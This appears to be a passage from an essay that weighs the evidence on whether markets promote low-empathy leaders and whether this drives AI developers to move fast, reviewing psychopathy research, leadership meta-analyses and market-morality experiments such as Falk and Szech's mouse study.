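# Whether markets select for low-empathy leaders, and how they shape the choices of AI developers

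## The claim and the premises it needs

Critics of capitalism have long held that markets put the wrong people in charge. Their current argument is roughly as follows. Companies compete for profit, and promotion to the top favours people who can dismiss staff, mislead customers or harm strangers without feeling troubled by it. Once in charge, these people pursue short-term profit and leave others to deal with the later damage. Private companies now build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so leaders of this kind are building AI too, and doing so too fast.

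The strongest version of the claim requires only that people with little empathy have a small advantage at each promotion, because that advantage compounds. Suppose one new employee in ten has very little empathy, and these employees are 1.3 times as likely as their colleagues to be promoted in each round. After five rounds, their ratio to their colleagues has grown by a factor of 1.3 to the fifth power, or about 3.7, so they hold about 29% of the posts at that level instead of 10%. These numbers are invented and illustrate only that a bias too slight to notice in any single decision could still change who runs the company.

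### Who has made the claim

The best-known source is Joel Bakan, a law professor at the University of British Columbia. Bakan (2003), in *The Corporation*, contends that the law creates the corporation to function much like a psychopathic personality. A documentary film of the same name carried the idea to a wide audience. Bakan starts from the legal fiction that a company is a person and asks what sort of person it would be. He then goes down a list of diagnostic criteria: callousness, recklessness with other people's safety, deceit, absence of guilt, and so on. His patient is the corporation as an institution, as Nace (2004), in *Putting Corporations on the Couch*, points out, and not any particular firm. Because the law obliges a company to pursue its own interest, Bakan writes in a passage that Publishers Weekly's *The Corporation* quotes, it "can neither recognize nor act upon moral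 reasons" for sparing others harm. (Lawyers dispute that reading of directors' duties.)

Robert Hare, the psychologist who devised the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy, appears in the film and agrees that a corporation could fit the profile. He later took much of this back in *Snakes in Suits* (2006), written with the organisational psychologist Paul Babiak, where he objected that the film-makers had picked the worst companies and that most firms in a random sample would not qualify. Chris MacDonald made a similar complaint in Business Ethics Blog's *The Corporation is Not a Psychopath* (2011). The film takes callousness from one company, deceit from another and recklessness from a third, across dozens of firms and several decades. The same method could make governments, churches or charities look psychopathic. The objection to the diagnosis is sound, but it doesn't address Bakan's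 point about what the company's rules reward. Retellings still tend to omit Hare's correction, as Third Bit's *The Corporation as Psychopath* does.

Bakan did not try to show that psychopaths run companies, though people often cite him as if he had. The Economist's *Are Corporations Psychopathic?* (2004) noted that the film does not blame the people in charge. A former head of Shell comes across as a kind man who offers tea to the protesters on his lawn. In *Interview Transcript*, Kall (2014) asked Bakan whether corporations had increased psychopathic behaviour. Bakan described a video game executive who is a good husband and father but, to keep his job, approves violent content for nine-year-olds that he would never let his own child see. Bakan added that corporate incentives make people more psychopathic over time. Both points are about how a job affects the person who holds it, rather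 than who gets the job.

The view that companies promote callous people comes from workplace psychologists. As late as 2010, *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare) described the earlier evidence as anecdotes, speculation and a few studies with small samples.

The most prominent person to make this argument about AI is Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He told Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, that for the owners of AI companies, "what's driving the research is short-term profits", while researchers follow their curiosity. A month later, he predicted mass unemployment alongside rising profits and blamed "the capitalist system" (Fortune, 2025). According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, Hinton told a New York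 conference in 2026 that a person with stock options who wanted a trillion dollars quickly would build a huge computer and get on with it, while a person interested in humanity's future might place many different bets.

None of these remarks is about the empathy of the people in charge. When Hinton asks for care, he means that developers should give the machines something like a maternal instinct. Two of his other comments count against blaming leaders' bad character. Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025) reports that he praised Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as a leader who understands the risks and wants to act on them. In *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he describes Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left its rival OpenAI over safety, as "caught in a bind". In his example, the founders have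 good intentions, but the company must raise money to compete, and that need pulls it away from its purpose.

### Two rival views

Hinton's remark about Anthropic belongs to a tradition that explains companies' conduct by their incentives and gives little weight to their leaders' psychology. The tradition is usually traced to Karl Marx, who wrote in the preface to *Capital* that he would treat individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". *Capitalism is sociopathic*, an article in the Australian socialist paper Red Flag, describes the mechanism. A firm must make a profit to survive, and must reinvest it to keep up with rivals that do the same. Its owner therefore has to hold down wages and push costs onto outsiders, whatever his character. Economists call such costs externalities. They fall on people who are not party to the transaction, so they never enter the firm's accounts.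 The article concludes that making one billionaire kinder would change nothing, since somebody else would take his place. It accepts that the very rich are more callous than other people, but treats their callousness mainly as a product of the system.

The opposite view is much older. Eighteenth-century writers believed that trade makes people gentler, and the economist Albert Hirschman revived their phrase for it, *doux commerce* (gentle commerce). *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) quotes Montesquieu's rule that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. Few writers of the period explained how this was supposed to work, and the fullest account Hirschman could find is in a commercial handbook of 1704. According to the handbook, a merchant depends on credit and so must avoid a reputation for dishonesty or arrogance, which teaches him to be prudent and reliable,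 or at least to appear so. Two centuries later, the sociologist Georg Simmel argued that competition has a similar effect, because rivals for a customer's favour have to study what the customer wants, sometimes before the customer knows it.

Hirschman set this optimism against a later theory, which he named the self-destruction thesis. The economist Fred Hirsch gave the theory its modern form in 1976. He argued that markets depend on trust, truthfulness and restraint inherited from older societies, and that the habit of calculating one's own advantage wears these away. Hirschman thought both theories could hold, because a society can use up its moral capital and replenish it at the same time. The useful task, in his view, is to find the conditions under which one outpaces the other.

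He supplied one such condition himself, which is that buyers and sellers must deal with each other repeatedly for ties to form. Such ties cannot form in the anonymous, perfectly competitive market of economic theory. This makes the gentle-commerce view less reassuring here. A merchant has reason to treat well the people whose custom or credit he needs, but much less reason to consider people who will never deal with him. Many of the people a dangerous technology could harm will never deal with its developer.

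### The five premises

Put together, the claim that capitalism selects callous leaders, and that AI suffers for it, needs all of the following:

1. People low in empathy reach leading posts more often than other people do.
2. Markets cause this, rather than hierarchy as such.
3. Leaders low in empathy choose differently from other leaders in the same post.
4. Markets reward short-term profit over long-term concern.
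5. All of this holds for AI developers.

Supporters of the claim tend not to address premise 2. Third Bit offers a plausible account of how callous people rise. Interviews favour confident and charming people, and in an organisation of thousands, those who decide on promotions rarely see candidates' daily conduct, so they rely on impressions. The same could happen in a ministry or an army, so the account doesn't require a market. The Economist made a related criticism of Bakan's film, tracing the film's central idea to the sociologist Max Weber. Weber thought that large bureaucracies of every kind detach people from ordinary morality, and he feared state bureaucracies more than corporate ones. If he was right, moving AI development from companies to governments would not by itself produce kinder leaders.

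Without premise 3, leaders' personalities would be irrelevant to the argument. Premise 4 can stand without the first three, and someone who explains conduct by incentives needs only premises 4 and 5. But premise 4 conflates short-termism, which means giving up long-run value for results now beyond what the firm's cost of capital justifies, with indifference to outsiders. A firm can be indifferent to outsiders without being short-termist, since a tobacco company can plan thirty years ahead and still ignore the people its product kills.

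Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that AI is advancing too fast. That also depends on how large the dangers are and what would be lost by delaying.

### Selection, formation and constraint

If leaders behave callously, three processes could be responsible. *Selection* determines who reaches a post and keeps it, through who applies, who gets chosen and who leaves. *Formation* changes a person's attitudes or conduct through training, office or power. *Constraint* is pressure that would push anyone in the post towards the same choice, whatever their character.

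A thought experiment separates them. A ruthless chief executive dies in office, and the board happens to appoint a caring woman it would normally have passed over. The owners, competitors, debts and law stay the same.

If selection explained the old conduct, the company changes within months. The new chief executive makes different decisions for as long as she stays, and her character does not change. When she retires, the board returns to its usual habits and picks someone like her predecessor.

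If formation explained leaders' low empathy, the same early improvement would fade. Years of power and deference would wear down the leader's concern for others, and a psychologist who tested her on her first day and again five years later would find a drop.

If markets constrain what any leader can choose, replacing a low-empathy leader with a more empathetic one changes almost nothing, even at the start. The new leader approves the same product for the same launch date, although she feels worse about it than her predecessor would have.

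If markets select low-empathy leaders, the remedy is to choose leaders differently. If holding power makes leaders less empathetic, the remedy is to limit how much power they hold and for how long. If competition constrains what any leader can do, neither remedy would help much, and the rules have to change for all the competitors together.

Selection and constraint are harder to tell apart in real cases. Suppose the new chief executive refuses to launch and the board dismisses her. This looks like selection because a caring person has left, but the board may have been ready to dismiss anyone who refused, including a ruthless man who wanted to delay for tactical reasons. In that case, constraint caused the dismissal and selection followed from it. The case of Red Flag's billionaire, whom somebody else would replace, is ambiguous in the same way. Selection also changes the company's conduct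 only if premise 3 holds. If caring and callous leaders make the same decisions, replacing one with the other makes no visible difference, and an outsider could easily mistake the result for constraint.

### What low empathy means

"Empathy" covers several abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others. *Affective empathy* is sharing another person's feeling, as when a friend's fear makes you afraid. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels, which successful swindlers do well. *Empathic concern* is feeling for another person's welfare, and this is what people usually mean when they complain that their leaders lack empathy.

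The distinction also matters for the gentle-commerce view. Simmel says competition sharpens a businessman's sense of what his customers want, which is cognitive empathy. A market could train people to read others closely and still promote those who care least about them, so Simmel's observation does not count against premise 1.

*Psychopathic traits* are boldness, meanness and weak self-restraint. Everyone has them to some degree, and a high score on a questionnaire is not a clinical diagnosis. For Hare's checklist, by contrast, a trained assessor scores a person on 20 items using an interview and official records, most often in prisons. According to Bakan, Hare told him that a person either is a psychopath or is not, and Bakan disagreed. Only meanness is close to a lack of empathic concern. A bold person stays calm under pressure and enjoys an audience, but may also be kind. Executives could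 therefore score high on psychopathic traits overall because of boldness alone, in which case their scores would be little evidence for premise 1.

### Whether low empathy means indifference to strangers

The claim also assumes that a leader with little empathy will neglect distant and future people. The psychologist Paul Bloom gives reasons to doubt this. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he uses "empathy" to mean affective empathy and compares it to a spotlight, because it focuses on one person, usually someone near, appealing or similar to oneself, and leaves out everyone else. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for medical treatment. Those asked to imagine her feelings were more inclined to move her ahead of children who might have needed the treatment more. Empathy does even less for future victims, who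 can't yet be identified. Bloom would rather people relied on compassion guided by cost-benefit reasoning.

Suppose two leaders of an AI company must each decide whether to delay a product for six months of extra safety tests, which would cost 200 employees their jobs. The first feels little for the people around her, but she is convinced that the lives of people a century from now count as much as her own. She orders the delay and dismisses the employees. The second is warm towards his colleagues, but his concern doesn't extend to people outside the company. He knows the 200 by name, cannot bring himself to let them go, and ships the product. Any test of empathic concern that asked about colleagues would rank him far above her, even though she is the safer leader on this decision for everyone outside the company.

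So the reverse of premise 3 could be true, at least for some decisions. But Bloom's argument only partly supports the cold leader. He rejects sharing other people's feelings but keeps compassion, which is a form of concern. A cold leader lacks that concern and has only her principles to guide her. It is an open question whether she would keep to them when a great deal of money depends on abandoning them, and she has one less reason to do so if she feels nothing for the people she might harm. Psychopathic traits also include weak self-restraint, and an impulsive person is poorly suited to protecting people's interests over the next century. If the callous people who reach the top are often impulsive too, far-sighted cold leaders are rare, and premise 3 holds for most of the others.

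## Whether people low in empathy are more likely to reach the top

People with psychopathic traits are slightly more likely than others to become leaders. Most of that advantage seems to come from boldness, and very little from coldness towards other people. The evidence for premise 1, that people low in empathy reach leadership positions more often than others, is therefore much weaker than headlines about psychopathic bosses suggest. The evidence for premise 2, that markets are the cause, is weaker still, because bold and self-important people also do well in armies and in politics.

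### How researchers measure the traits

Hare's checklist is poorly suited to executives because few of them have the kind of file that prisons keep on inmates. The assessor gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and researchers usually treat a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. Male offenders average about 22. Only four items concern feeling: lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. Four more concern charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, and most of the rest concern an impulsive or criminal way of life.

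An executive could be as callous and manipulative as a person can be, yet plan carefully, stay married and never break a law. She would get full marks on eight items, for a total of 16, well below the cut-off of 30. Anyone who counts only people above the cut-off would miss her, although she is the kind of leader critics of capitalism have in mind.

Research on working adults relies more on questionnaires. One of the most widely used, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, gives separate scores for fearless dominance (boldness and calm under stress), self-centred impulsivity, and coldheartedness (weak feelings of empathy, guilt, love and loyalty). Only the coldheartedness score is relevant to premise 1.

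Manipulative people may lie about themselves on questionnaires. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which people who scored high on psychopathy questionnaires tended to make less effort to look good. This is more reassuring for an anonymous survey than for one where a manager's employer will see the answers. People may also exaggerate their success. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found that narcissists, who are grandiose and feel entitled to admiration, rate themselves as better leaders than other people rate themselves, but their bosses, colleagues and subordinates don't rate them any higher.

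Researchers can instead ask the people who work for a manager, and *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* describes a questionnaire for doing so. Subordinates who rated their manager as bolder tended to describe the manager as less abusive and more inclined to put staff first. Those who rated their manager as meaner or more impulsive tended to report the opposite, which is another reason not to rely on a total score. Subordinates' ratings have their own weakness, since an employee who resents losing a bonus may call his manager both cold and abusive.

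### Where the popular percentages come from

The most careful prevalence figure, from Babiak and colleagues, is about 4%. Babiak, a consultant to seven US companies, used Hare's psychopathy checklist to score 203 staff whom the companies had picked for management development programmes. Of these, 158 were already managers, from supervisors up to chief executives, and 45 supervised nobody. Eight of the 203 (3.9%) scored 30 or more. With so few cases, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Babiak was also the only rater, although he sometimes consulted Hare. He had talked to the participants' bosses and subordinates, whose opinions could have influenced his scores.

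Four-fifths of the participants scored between 0 and 3. When the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, the corporate sample averaged slightly lower than a general community sample. But 5.9% of the corporate sample reached the threshold for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of the community sample. The corporate sample's points came more from the items on charm and manipulation than from those on feeling.

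The study found a correlation of 0.02 between checklist score and rank, which is effectively zero. Nine people scored 25 or more, and the paper gives the posts of seven: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one person in another management role. None of those seven was among the 21 chief executives and presidents in the sample. Even so, later writers have cited the study as evidence that psychopathic managers rise higher in companies. The Psychologist, for example, reported that high scorers tended to hold more senior posts.

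In the strongest version of the claim, a small advantage at each promotion compounds, so vice-presidents should score higher than supervisors. Babiak and his colleagues found no sign of this, but their sample of 203 people was too small to rule it out. Their result is compatible with any true correlation between rank and score from about −0.12 to 0.16.

The claim that one chief executive in five is a psychopath has a much weaker basis. It comes from a September 2016 conference talk by Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist then working on his doctorate. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, Brooks and his colleagues Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom studied 261 supply-chain management professionals and reported "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits in 21% of them. Procurious' *Is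 Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?* describes the participants as supply-chain managers who answered a global survey. By the day after the talk, Agerholm (2016) had described them as chief executives in *One in five CEOs are psychopaths, new study finds*.

In June 2017, a journal retracted a paper by Brooks and Fritzon that contained the one-in-five figure. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018), a site that tracks withdrawn research, that she had accidentally paraphrased another student's thesis, believing Brooks had written the passage. The other student's university had complained, and Fritzon's own university had investigated. The retraction didn't concern the figure's accuracy, and the paper was a review article that came out a week after newspapers ran the story. The retraction therefore doesn't refute the survey of 261 people. The problem with the survey is that it sampled a single profession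 and not chief executives.

Croom (2021) wrote in *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* that 12% of senior corporate leaders display a range of psychopathic traits, which would be up to 12 times the rate in the general population, but he gave no sample or method. The number probably comes from *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021), which studied two groups of executives, one drawn entirely from procurement. Unlike Babiak, Croom and his colleagues found a significant link between psychopathic traits and seniority. *Problem personalities in the workplace*, which introduces a screening test for companies, acknowledges that very little research had tested whether such traits are an advantage in business, despite the idea's popularity in the media.

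A high percentage can result from who volunteers and where researchers set the cut-off. Lilienfeld and colleagues recruited 3,388 people through a *Scientific American Mind* article called "Wisdom from Psychopaths", and these volunteers scored far above the test's norm group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, about a quarter of the volunteers would score above a cut-off that only 2% of the norm group exceeds. This does not mean that a quarter of the magazine's readers are psychopaths. A percentage of executives likewise means little unless researchers choose the executives at random and apply the same test and cut-off to people in other jobs.

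Some psychopaths hold white-collar jobs. *Finding psychopaths in white-collar jobs* (Boddy, Taplin and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for this in reply to researchers who doubted it. But premise 1 requires callous people to be more common at the top than lower down.

### What the correlations amount to

A better test is to measure psychopathic tendencies in people of all kinds and see whether high scorers lead more often. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples of this sort. It distinguished leadership emergence, which means reaching a leading position or coming across as a leader, from effectiveness, which means leading well. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive link with emergence and a weak negative link with effectiveness. Credé told Iowa State University's news service that the team had found "nothing to suggest every executive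 suite is staffed by psychopaths".

The results differed between men and women. Landay and Harms write in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with the same tendencies were less likely to get good ratings as leaders. The ratings came from supervisors, colleagues, subordinates and the leaders themselves, so they could reflect what people expect of men and women as well as how each performed. If so, part of any advantage for men comes from evaluators judging the same behavior less harshly in them, and a company could reduce it by changing how it judges candidates.

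The link with effectiveness was also curved. Leaders with moderate psychopathic tendencies were the most effective, and those with very low or very high levels did worse. Landay and Harms suggest that leaders at the low end may lack the boldness to make hard decisions when the outcome is uncertain, while those at the high end are reckless and nasty. If they are right about the low end, the curve is evidence that some boldness helps, but not that coldness does.

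Lilienfeld and colleagues' survey found a weak link between psychopathy and holding leading positions. Participants reported how many such positions they had ever held, including posts in clubs and politics. The number correlated 0.13 with the total psychopathy score, 0.15 with boldness and only 0.05 with coldheartedness. By the usual convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 people and 100 leading posts. If one of these traits made no difference, 10 of the 100 people who score highest on it would hold leading posts. The table shows how many would hold them at the correlations in the survey, assuming that the trait and success in winning posts both follow bell curves.

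| Trait | Correlation with leading posts | Leaders among the 100 highest scorers | Leaders among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait with no effect | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Coldheartedness | 0.05 | about 12 | about 88 |
| Total psychopathy score | 0.13 | about 14 | about 86 |
| Boldness | 0.15 | about 15 | about 85 |

A person in the least empathetic tenth would have roughly a 1 in 9 chance of holding a leading post, compared with 1 in 10 for everyone else. In the invented example of five promotions, very unempathetic people went from 10% of junior staff to 29% of senior posts. Here they go from 10% of people to about 12% of leading posts. The survey counted posts held at any point in people's lives so far, so the 12% already includes any compounding, and applying the advantage again for each promotion would count it twice.

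Two other results from the survey agree with this. Coldheartedness had almost no correlation with earnings (−0.01), and people who had been managers were barely colder than people who had not. But the survey has serious limits. Its participants were volunteers with an interest in psychopaths, and anyone who had headed a group project counted as a manager. A survey like this also includes almost no one competing for the few hundred top jobs, where callous people could still have a larger advantage. Because participants answered only once, the survey can't show whether their traits came before their posts or holding power changed them.

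Psychologists define narcissism partly by a lack of empathy. Grijalva and colleagues pooled the research and found that narcissists emerge as leaders more often, but that extraversion explained the whole link, so the more narcissistic of two equally outgoing candidates had no advantage. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* similarly argues that people seem leaderlike mainly because of traits that help them get ahead of others, such as extraversion. Grijalva and her colleagues also found that leaders with middling levels of narcissism were the most effective, a pattern much like the one for psychopathy.

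In a study by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, groups without a leader met over several weeks. After the first meeting, members called the narcissists in their group confident and entertaining. By the last, they called the same people hostile, arrogant and cold. A company that chooses a leader after a few interviews sees the candidates as group members saw each other at first. One that promotes from within can learn from people who have known the candidates for years, provided that it asks them.

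Companies do not always ask for feedback on potential leaders, or act on it when they get it. In Babiak's sample, people with higher checklist scores came across as better communicators and strategic thinkers, but they were much worse team players and had poorer performance appraisals. Even so, their companies had listed some of the highest scorers as having high potential. Babiak and his colleagues think that executives judge potential largely by gut feeling, and that bad reviews rarely change their minds once they have decided somebody is a future leader.

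People with more psychopathic traits do worse at their jobs on average. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and found that those with more of these traits performed their tasks less well, gave colleagues less voluntary help, and did more harm at work, a category that includes bullying and sabotage. An earlier review of 245 samples, *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, also linked psychopathy to poorer performance, but only weakly. Roth and Klehe call their effects substantial but add that they vary with rank, so results from junior staff may not hold for executives.

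Hedrih (2026) explains in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* that most of the harm to performance came from "secondary" psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile kind. "Primary" psychopathy, which is cold, fearless and calculating, did less harm. Defenders of premise 1 could reasonably argue that if companies remove impulsive people for performing badly, the callous people who remain will mostly be self-controlled. Those people could be over-represented near the top even if callous people in general are not. The available correlations don't rule this out, because they either combine both kinds of psychopathy or come from people far below the top.

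### Evidence that kinder people do as well

*Personality and leadership* (2002), a meta-analysis of 73 samples, gives little sign that callousness helps people rise. Agreeableness, the trait that covers sympathy, trust and cooperation, had a correlation of 0.08 with leadership, so agreeable people did very slightly better. Extraversion had a much stronger correlation, at 0.31. However, these figures combine becoming a leader with leading well, so agreeable people's better performance as leaders could hide a small disadvantage in becoming one.

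Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They compared personality tests that people had taken as students with how much power the same people had at work about 14 years later. Since the tests came first, power cannot have created the traits. The disagreeable students had gained no more power than the others. Disagreeable people gained some power by intimidating others, but lost about as much by being less generous and helpful. This is the most direct test of premise 1, and the result is evidence against the premise. But a study of several hundred graduates includes few people, if any, who run large companies.

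The largest set of data on chief executives comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take the same military enlistment tests. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results for more than a million men to their later careers. The tests included an interview with a psychologist, who judged qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The typical chief executive of a large company ranked in about the top 5% of men on intelligence, interview score and height combined. A severely impulsive or unstable man would struggle to score so well, but a calm and callous one might not, because the psychologist was judging how he would cope with military service rather than how much he cared about others.

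Companies also seem to want leaders who are good with people. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) studied a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for top jobs, based on long interviews. Candidates for chief executive stood out for charisma and for getting things done. Among the candidates assessed, those with better interpersonal skills were more likely to get the job. In *The Demand for Executive Skills*, Hansen, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) analysed job descriptions for senior executives and found that employers had come to place more weight on social skills, especially large firms and those that depend heavily on information.

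These two studies count against the idea that boards look for ruthless leaders, but social skills depend more on cognitive empathy than on empathic concern. The psychopathic managers in Babiak's sample received high ratings for communication. A company that advertises for social skills might attract more people like these managers, unless it also asks candidates' former subordinates how they were treated.

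### Markets compared with other hierarchies

Premise 2 is true only if callous people rise further in business than in other hierarchies, but some of the best evidence for the appeal of bold and self-important leaders comes from the military and politics, where markets don't choose the leaders. Grijalva and colleagues cite a study that followed cadets at a military school and found that the more narcissistic ones developed further as leaders and performed better. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe their earlier study of 42 American presidents, in which experts on each president rated his personality. Presidents with higher estimated boldness also had higher ratings for leadership, communication and handling crises.

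The magazine survey allows a rough comparison of coldheartedness across jobs. Its 87 respondents in dangerous work, such as police officers, firefighters, soldiers and emergency medical staff, scored almost half a standard deviation higher than people in safer jobs. The gap between people who had been managers and people who had not was about a tenth of that size. Businesspeople, lawyers and mental health professionals did not differ significantly on coldheartedness, although businesspeople were more impulsive and self-centred than mental health professionals. The dangerous-work group is small, its definition also covers lumberjacks and bobsledders, and paramedics may need some emotional distance to do their job. Still, many of the colder people in the survey were in public service, where profit has little to do with who gets hired.

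Economists have studied the related question of whether dishonest people prefer to work for the state. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) asked students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that an individual student had lied, but a student who reported an improbable run of high numbers had very likely cheated. The students who seemed to cheat more were more likely to want a government job.

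Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) used a similar dice game with Danish students in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* and got the opposite result. The honest students wanted to work for the state, and the dishonest ones leaned towards the private sector.

The most likely reason for the difference is what each job offers. An Indian official may have chances to take bribes, while a Danish one has few and could often earn more in a company. If so, people who care mainly about money choose government in some countries and business in others, depending on where they can make more. For premise 2, this means markets can attract selfish people, but so can a state that lets its officials enrich themselves. However, neither study measured empathy, and a person who cheats at dice can still be devoted to his patients. Wanting a post also doesn't show that someone will reach the top.

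In politics, voters and parties choose the leaders. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the Swedish enlistment tests to compare politicians with the rest of the population. The politicians scored higher on both intelligence and the psychologist's interview, as chief executives do. So elections and company boards in Sweden seem to reward some of the same abilities, at least among men. Sweden has little corruption and strong parties, and the results might differ in a country where politicians routinely get rich.

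### What a proper test would need

A convincing test of premises 1 and 2 would measure people's empathic concern before their careers begin, in their twenties or earlier, and separately from boldness and impulsivity. Researchers would question both the participants and people who know them, then follow everyone for several decades through companies, government departments, armies, charities and political parties. For each promotion they would need to know who applied, who got the post and who left, because a shortage of caring people at the top could mean that boards reject them or that they never want the job.

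To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as the 0.05 between coldheartedness and holding a leadership position, such a study would need about 3,100 people. To have the same chance of showing that the correlation is 0.05 higher in business than in government, it would need about 6,300 people in each, or more than 12,000 in all. Even a sample that large might include only a handful of chief executives of large companies, so a study of the very top would have to draw on national registers.

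None of the studies above meets these conditions. Babiak assessed people whom companies had already selected, and the magazine surveyed people only once. Anderson and colleagues measured personality before people gained power, but they did not follow enough people to compare business with government. The Swedish registers come closest. They cover most men of several generations and record which ones went on to run a company or win an election, but they include very few women and no measure of concern for other people.

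## Whether markets and power change how people treat others

Leaders could be colder than the people they lead even if companies ignored empathy when promoting them, because the work itself might change them. Researchers can test this effect more directly than they can test selection, because they can randomly assign ordinary people to a market and watch what they do. Competition seems to make people behave slightly worse on average, but the results depend heavily on the experiment's design. The best evidence that a career changes how leaders treat others comes from business education. The evidence that power reduces empathy is weak.

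### The mouse experiment

In *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), participants could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse participants saved. Participants saw a video of a mouse dying before they decided.

Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros or save the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller. If they agreed on how to split 20 euros, each took a share and the mouse died; otherwise they got nothing and the mouse lived. A third group traded in a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet (2013).

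About 46% of those who decided alone took the 10 euros. In the two-person market, 72% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, and in the larger market about 76% were. Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken people's moral values.

One explanation is shared guilt. A deal needs two people, so each can feel only half responsible. Another is that people think someone else will do it anyway. That excuse works better in the larger market, where a buyer whom one seller turns away can go to another, so a refusal may change which mouse dies but not how many do. It doesn't work in a two-person market, because either person can save the mouse by refusing. Most of the increase in willingness had already appeared there, so this excuse cannot explain most of it.

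The second excuse does have an effect when researchers test it separately. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put people in groups of eight who decided simultaneously whether to take money. If even one person took it, eight mice died. Significantly more people agreed to the killing than when each decided alone about one mouse. Suppose each of the other seven has a 46% chance of taking the money. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3%, so one person's refusal would save the mice about once in 75 tries. This experiment had no buyers, sellers or prices, and a committee of civil servants could reason the same way, so the result is weak evidence against markets in particular.

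### Objections to the design

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that Falk and Szech labelled their market and non-market treatments the wrong way round. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and decides alone, like the participants who did not bargain. Bargaining over how to divide a known sum is more typical of wage negotiations or diplomacy. On this reading, people behaved better in the market than outside it. The argument is reasonable for shoppers but less so for executives, who spend much of their time negotiating with investors, suppliers and staff, so the bargaining treatment may be more relevant to how business affects leaders.

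Breyer and Weimann also note that about as many mice died in the two-person market (47.7%) as when people decided alone (45.9%). But a death in the two-person market required two people to agree, so similar death rates do not imply equal concern for the mice. Falk and Szech's benchmark was 21%, the chance that two random people would both accept 10 euros or less. Breyer and Weimann correctly reply that this is too low, because a person who would accept 4 euros can make a deal with one who insists on 16. The right benchmark is the share of random pairs whose minimum prices add up to 20 euros or less, which is probably higher than 21% but lower than 46%. Comparing the raw death rates therefore makes the market look better than it was.

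Their most damaging objection is that several things changed at once. People who worked alone decided once, for a guaranteed payment, while the bargainers played ten rounds knowing that only one round, drawn at random, would count.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether repeated rounds explained the result. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The experimenters would make the donation unless participants took up to 20 francs for themselves. In a separate test, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate. The researchers then ran market and non-market versions with one round and with ten. The table shows the share of people willing to take 10 francs or less and forgo the donation.

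| Version | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Market | 42% | 75% | 57% |

Falk and Szech compared one round without a market to ten rounds with one. That comparison gives a rise from 41% to 75%, but the market makes no significant difference when the number of rounds is equal.

Part of the increase over ten rounds comes from the scoring. Falk and Szech recorded each person's lowest price in any round, so someone who held out nine times and gave in once counted as willing. Using the median price instead cuts the non-market increase from 28 percentage points to 16. Most of the people who played ten rounds without a market changed their price at least once. About 90% of these people would take 10 francs or less in their least moral round, but only 42% would in their most moral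 round. Bartling and his colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. Behaviour did not worsen steadily from round to round, so the results don't suggest that trading gradually corrupted people.

If repeated decisions give people more chances to lapse, this would affect leaders in any organisation, because they make many decisions over a career. Officials who approve permits every week would face the same temptation as executives who approve products.

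### When buyers can pay to avoid harm

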